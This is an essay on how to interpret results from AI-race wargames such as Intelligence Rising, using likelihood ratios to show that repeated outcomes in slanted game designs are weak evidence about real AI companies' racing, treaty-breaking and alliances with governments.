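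American wargames about Vietnam in the 1960s are a more hopeful example. War on the Rocks reports that their findings were remarkably consistent even though the players, the situation and the design of the games changed. In a 1962 game, the team opposing the United States aimed to win "even though it might take years", and the lesson was that American troops, once sent, would be there for some time. A result that recurs across different designs is less likely to come from one designer's assumptions. However, people have more reason to remember these games because the war turned out to be long. A fair test of consistency would also have to include series of games whose findings agreed but were wrong.

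Comparing two versions of one game, as experimental wargames do, can also help. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues see wargames as a way to study rare events and decisions that are hard to observe. If the gap between the game and the real world is the same in both versions, it cancels out, and an organiser can learn something about incentives without trusting either frequency. But the evidence about incentives is weak, because the gap may differ between versions. Players who risk nothing may ignore a small chance of disaster that would frighten a real executive, so a game could underestimate the effect of making AI more dangerous.

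### What one race is worth, and 43

Runs can also be evidence for or against a yes-or-no claim, such as "real companies would race in this position". Suppose a race appears in 90 per cent of runs if the claim is true and in 70 per cent if it is false, because the rules encourage racing either way. The likelihood ratio for a single run with a race is then 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.3, meaning that such a run is about 1.3 times as likely if the claim is true. Someone who thought the claim had an even chance of being true should now give it odds of about 1.3 to 1, or a probability of about 56 per cent.

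The 43 runs share their rules, facilitators and participant pool. If every run contained a race, whatever made the first group race, apart from the pressures that real companies face, probably affected the other 42 groups too. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the ratio by itself 43 times, which would give odds of about 49,000 to 1.

A simple model shows how misleading the multiplication can be. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the rules force a race in every run, whatever real companies would do. Otherwise players choose freely, and they race in 75 per cent of runs if real companies would race and in 25 per cent if they wouldn't. The probability of a race in a single run is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if real companies would race and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 if they wouldn't, the same figures as before. The table shows the likelihood ratio for longer series in which every run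 contains a race.

| Runs, all with a race | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.04 |
| 43 | 1.00 |

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result isn't evidence either way. After 43 races in a row, the best explanation is that the rules force a race, which they would do whether or not real companies would race. Two runs with a race and one without would be much better evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, because the run without a race shows that the players had a choice. The rules of real games rarely force anything completely, so the effect will usually be weaker than this. But an organiser who finds the same event in every run should check whether players could have avoided it before treating it as evidence about the real world.

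### Results that go against the slant

Suppose again that a run has a 90 per cent chance of producing a race if real companies would race, and a 70 per cent chance if they wouldn't. A run without a race then has a 10 per cent chance if they would and a 30 per cent chance if they wouldn't, so it is three times as likely if they wouldn't. A run with a race is only 1.3 times as likely if they would. When a game is slanted towards an event, a run without the event is therefore stronger evidence than a run with it.

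Surprising results can also come from mistakes, bored players or lucky dice, so the organiser has to find out what caused them. Rubel discusses a Japanese wargame held before the Battle of Midway in 1942, in which the umpires restored an aircraft carrier that American bombers had sunk. Rubel thinks they were right, since the sinking depended on a very improbable dice roll. But somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway, and the planners seem to have ignored the question because their plan depended on surprise. The ambush deserved attention because there was a reason it could happen outside the game. Rubel calls unwelcome results of this kind "whispers", and recommends that people with no stake in the sponsor's plans analyse the games.

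### Racing, broken agreements and alliances

The design of Intelligence Rising favours racing between companies more clearly than any other outcome, so another run with a race adds little evidence that real companies would race. It would be more useful to compare these runs with ones where companies win in a different way, for example by staying profitable and avoiding accidents until the end. If companies raced just as often, the original winning conditions probably wouldn't be the cause of the racing. If they raced much less, the next step would be to find out which winning conditions are closer to the incentives of real companies.

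Outside the game, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe well-funded companies racing to acquire as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI, as possible. This is evidence that companies compete on investment, but not that they drop safety measures when a rival gets ahead. Researchers could check for that by comparing how long companies test new models soon after a rival's release with how long they test them at other times. Within the game, the most informative runs would be those in which two companies that both wanted to win slowed down without a treaty.

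The frequency of broken agreements needs more cautious interpretation because of the defection check and the fixed ending. Runs without either would be the most useful comparison. Experiments outside wargaming give some reason to expect less cheating. *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014) discusses laboratory games in which people cooperate although standard game theory predicts betrayal. But those participants don't face a rival who might gain overwhelming power, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how parties to an AI treaty would act.

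The history of arms control is closer to the subject, and coders could apply one codebook to both real treaties and treaties in the game. They would have to allow for undiscovered cheating, which facilitators know about but historians don't. They would also have to compare treaties with similar numbers of parties.

When a treaty lasts until the end of a run even though the facilitator has invited every party to cheat, it has held despite the game's slant toward cheating. That makes it better evidence that such treaties can work than a broken treaty is that they can't. The evidence would be stronger still if the players were strangers with opposing views. The "handful of games" in which players coordinated successfully may therefore be worth writing up in more detail than the many in which they failed.

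The number of teams creates much of the slant toward alliances between companies and their home governments. With one government and one company from each country, every team has an obvious partner. An organiser could test how much this matters by adding two more American companies, so that the American government has to choose among them, or by letting a foreign government make an equally good offer. If companies still sided with their home governments, national loyalty or law would be a more likely explanation than a lack of alternatives.

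There is more real-world evidence about alliances between governments and AI companies than about secret cheating, because many contracts, shareholdings and laws are public. Researchers could count these alliances now and repeat the count every year. They would need a strict definition, such as government control over which models a company releases, because a broad one would include almost any large company that sells to the state. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots also favoured close cooperation with AI companies, but the scenario included a company's request for help, so their willingness to help was expected.

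The Chinese company and government teams in Intelligence Rising may merge only because the mostly Western players expect them to, so another merger among similar players should hardly change our estimate of how likely a real one is. We would learn more from games played by several groups of Chinese officials and executives, particularly if they kept the company and the government apart.
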